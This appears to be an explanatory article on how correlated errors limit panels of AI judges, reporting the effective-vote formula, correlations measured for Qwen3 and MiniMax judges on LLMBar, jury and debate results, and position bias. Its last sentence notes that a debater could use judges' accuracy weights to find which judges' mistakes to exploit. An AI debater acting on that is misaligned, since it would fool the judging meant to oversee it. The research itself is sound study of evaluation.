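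Many researchers use panels of AI models as judges, so they can measure how often the models make the same mistakes. The usual measure is a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if one judge's mistake reveals nothing about whether another will make it, and 1 if they always err together. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how much voting reduces random variation in a panel's errors. It implies that *K* equally accurate judges are worth about

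*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.44, for example, nine judges are worth only about two.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured these correlations in July 2026 in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. They asked the same model to judge a pair of answers several times, with enough randomness for its verdict to vary, and took a majority vote. On LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to mislead judges, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for panels of Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for panels of MiniMax models. By the formula above, five votes from a Qwen3 model are worth barely more than one, and five from a MiniMax model are worth about 1.3.

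The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time alone, 47.5% with three votes and 48.2% with five. This is a slightly odd demonstration, because independent votes from a judge that is usually wrong should make the panel worse. A more general test compared predicted and actual accuracy across all the single-model panels. On LLMBar, predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 percentage points. When Yang and colleagues took ρ into account, the typical error fell to 0.8 points.

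Asking one model several times is the easiest way to get correlated votes, but Yang and colleagues found that panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their votes were independent. In *SLMJury*, the best of ten three-judge panels drawn from five strong models was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best judge alone, and the worst panel was right 88.82% of the time. Under the one set of debating rules that *SLMJury* tested, letting the judges debate each other never beat the strongest member of the group.

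*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reaches a similar result with nine judges, whose votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. The best judge alone did better than the panel, because majority voting diluted its vote with weaker, largely redundant ones. But earlier researchers found that a varied panel of small models could beat a single large one. Picking the best judge also requires a set of questions with known answers, and the judge that does best on those may not be best on the questions that people need debate for.

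Two judges may make the same mistakes because the same questions are hard for both, so high correlations do not by themselves show that a panel is biased. But some of the errors come from how the answers are presented. When Yang and colleagues reversed the order of the two answers, even one of the stronger models, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts. Asking that model twice, once in each order, would expose the bias and costs less than a jury, while asking it five times in the same order would mostly repeat the bias.

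Biases that nobody has thought to test for are harder to deal with. A designer could mix human judges with different training and AI judges from different companies, then measure how often they get the same questions wrong, using questions with known answers. Voudouris's institute, UK AISI, lists how to weight judges' responses among the problems it wants researchers to work on. Weights based on past accuracy would help with ordinary questions, but a debater could also use them to work out which judges' mistakes are most worth exploiting.
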